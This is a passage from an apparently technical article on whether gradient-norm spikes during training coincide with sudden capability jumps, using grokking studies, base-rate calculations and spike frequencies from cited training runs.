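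With the error fixed, the spikes disappeared and the networks still generalised. On a modular addition task with weight decay, they generalised faster in all five seeds and reached 100% test accuracy, compared with an average of 94% for ordinary software. On another task without weight decay, a single spike cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%, while the repaired version reached 85%. Barron and colleagues explain the older results by noting that a spike can enlarge the weights and so reduce the effective learning rate, which helps some networks that have no weight decay. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) also cites earlier evidence that grokking can occur without these spikes.

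A spike can thus coincide with a jump but be unnecessary for it, or even harmful. The parallel is limited because these spikes come from rounding, while a spike at a reward jump may come from a batch full of useful successes. *Training, learning and inference* (Wang, 2026) reports a related result for a small language model under supervised training. Pausing changes to the weights or the optimiser delayed new abilities by 800 to 1,800 steps, but changing the gradient-clipping threshold did not produce the same delays. The report gives few details and does not examine spikes separately.

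### How often would a spike mark a jump?

Even if every jump came with a spike, most spikes could have nothing to do with jumps. Suppose a run of 1,000 updates contains 20 spikes and one jump, and count the jump as a single update. Then

$$P(\text{jump}\mid\text{spike})=\frac{P(\text{spike}\mid\text{jump})\,P(\text{jump})}{P(\text{spike})}\le\frac{1\times0.001}{0.02}=5\%$$

Someone who announced a breakthrough at every spike would be wrong at least 19 times out of 20.

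People usually notice the jump first and then look for a spike beside it. Most jumps last longer than one update, which makes a match easier to find. If a jump takes 50 updates in a 1,000-update run and 20 spikes fall at random, at least one lands inside the jump 64% of the time, so finding one there is weak evidence of a connection. It would be stronger evidence if the tallest spike of the whole run fell within the jump, since that would happen by chance only 5% of the time.

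The number of spikes depends on the run and on how a spike is defined. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) flags an update when its gradient norm is more than five times the median of the previous 100. In 32 supervised runs, this rule flagged 4,089 of 11,598,336 updates, or about 0.035%. In the pretraining run of *OPEN-1B*, the norm exceeded the clipping threshold on 0.16% of steps once training had settled, always in isolated events that probably came from unusual batches. At the lower rate, a given 50-update jump would contain a spike by chance less than 2% of the time, so finding one there would be good evidence that spikes accompany jumps.

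Rollouts make reinforcement learning noisier, so these rates don't carry over directly. Each run needs its own spike count, with a threshold chosen before anyone looks at the reward curve. Otherwise it is easy to raise the threshold until the only spike left is the one at the jump.
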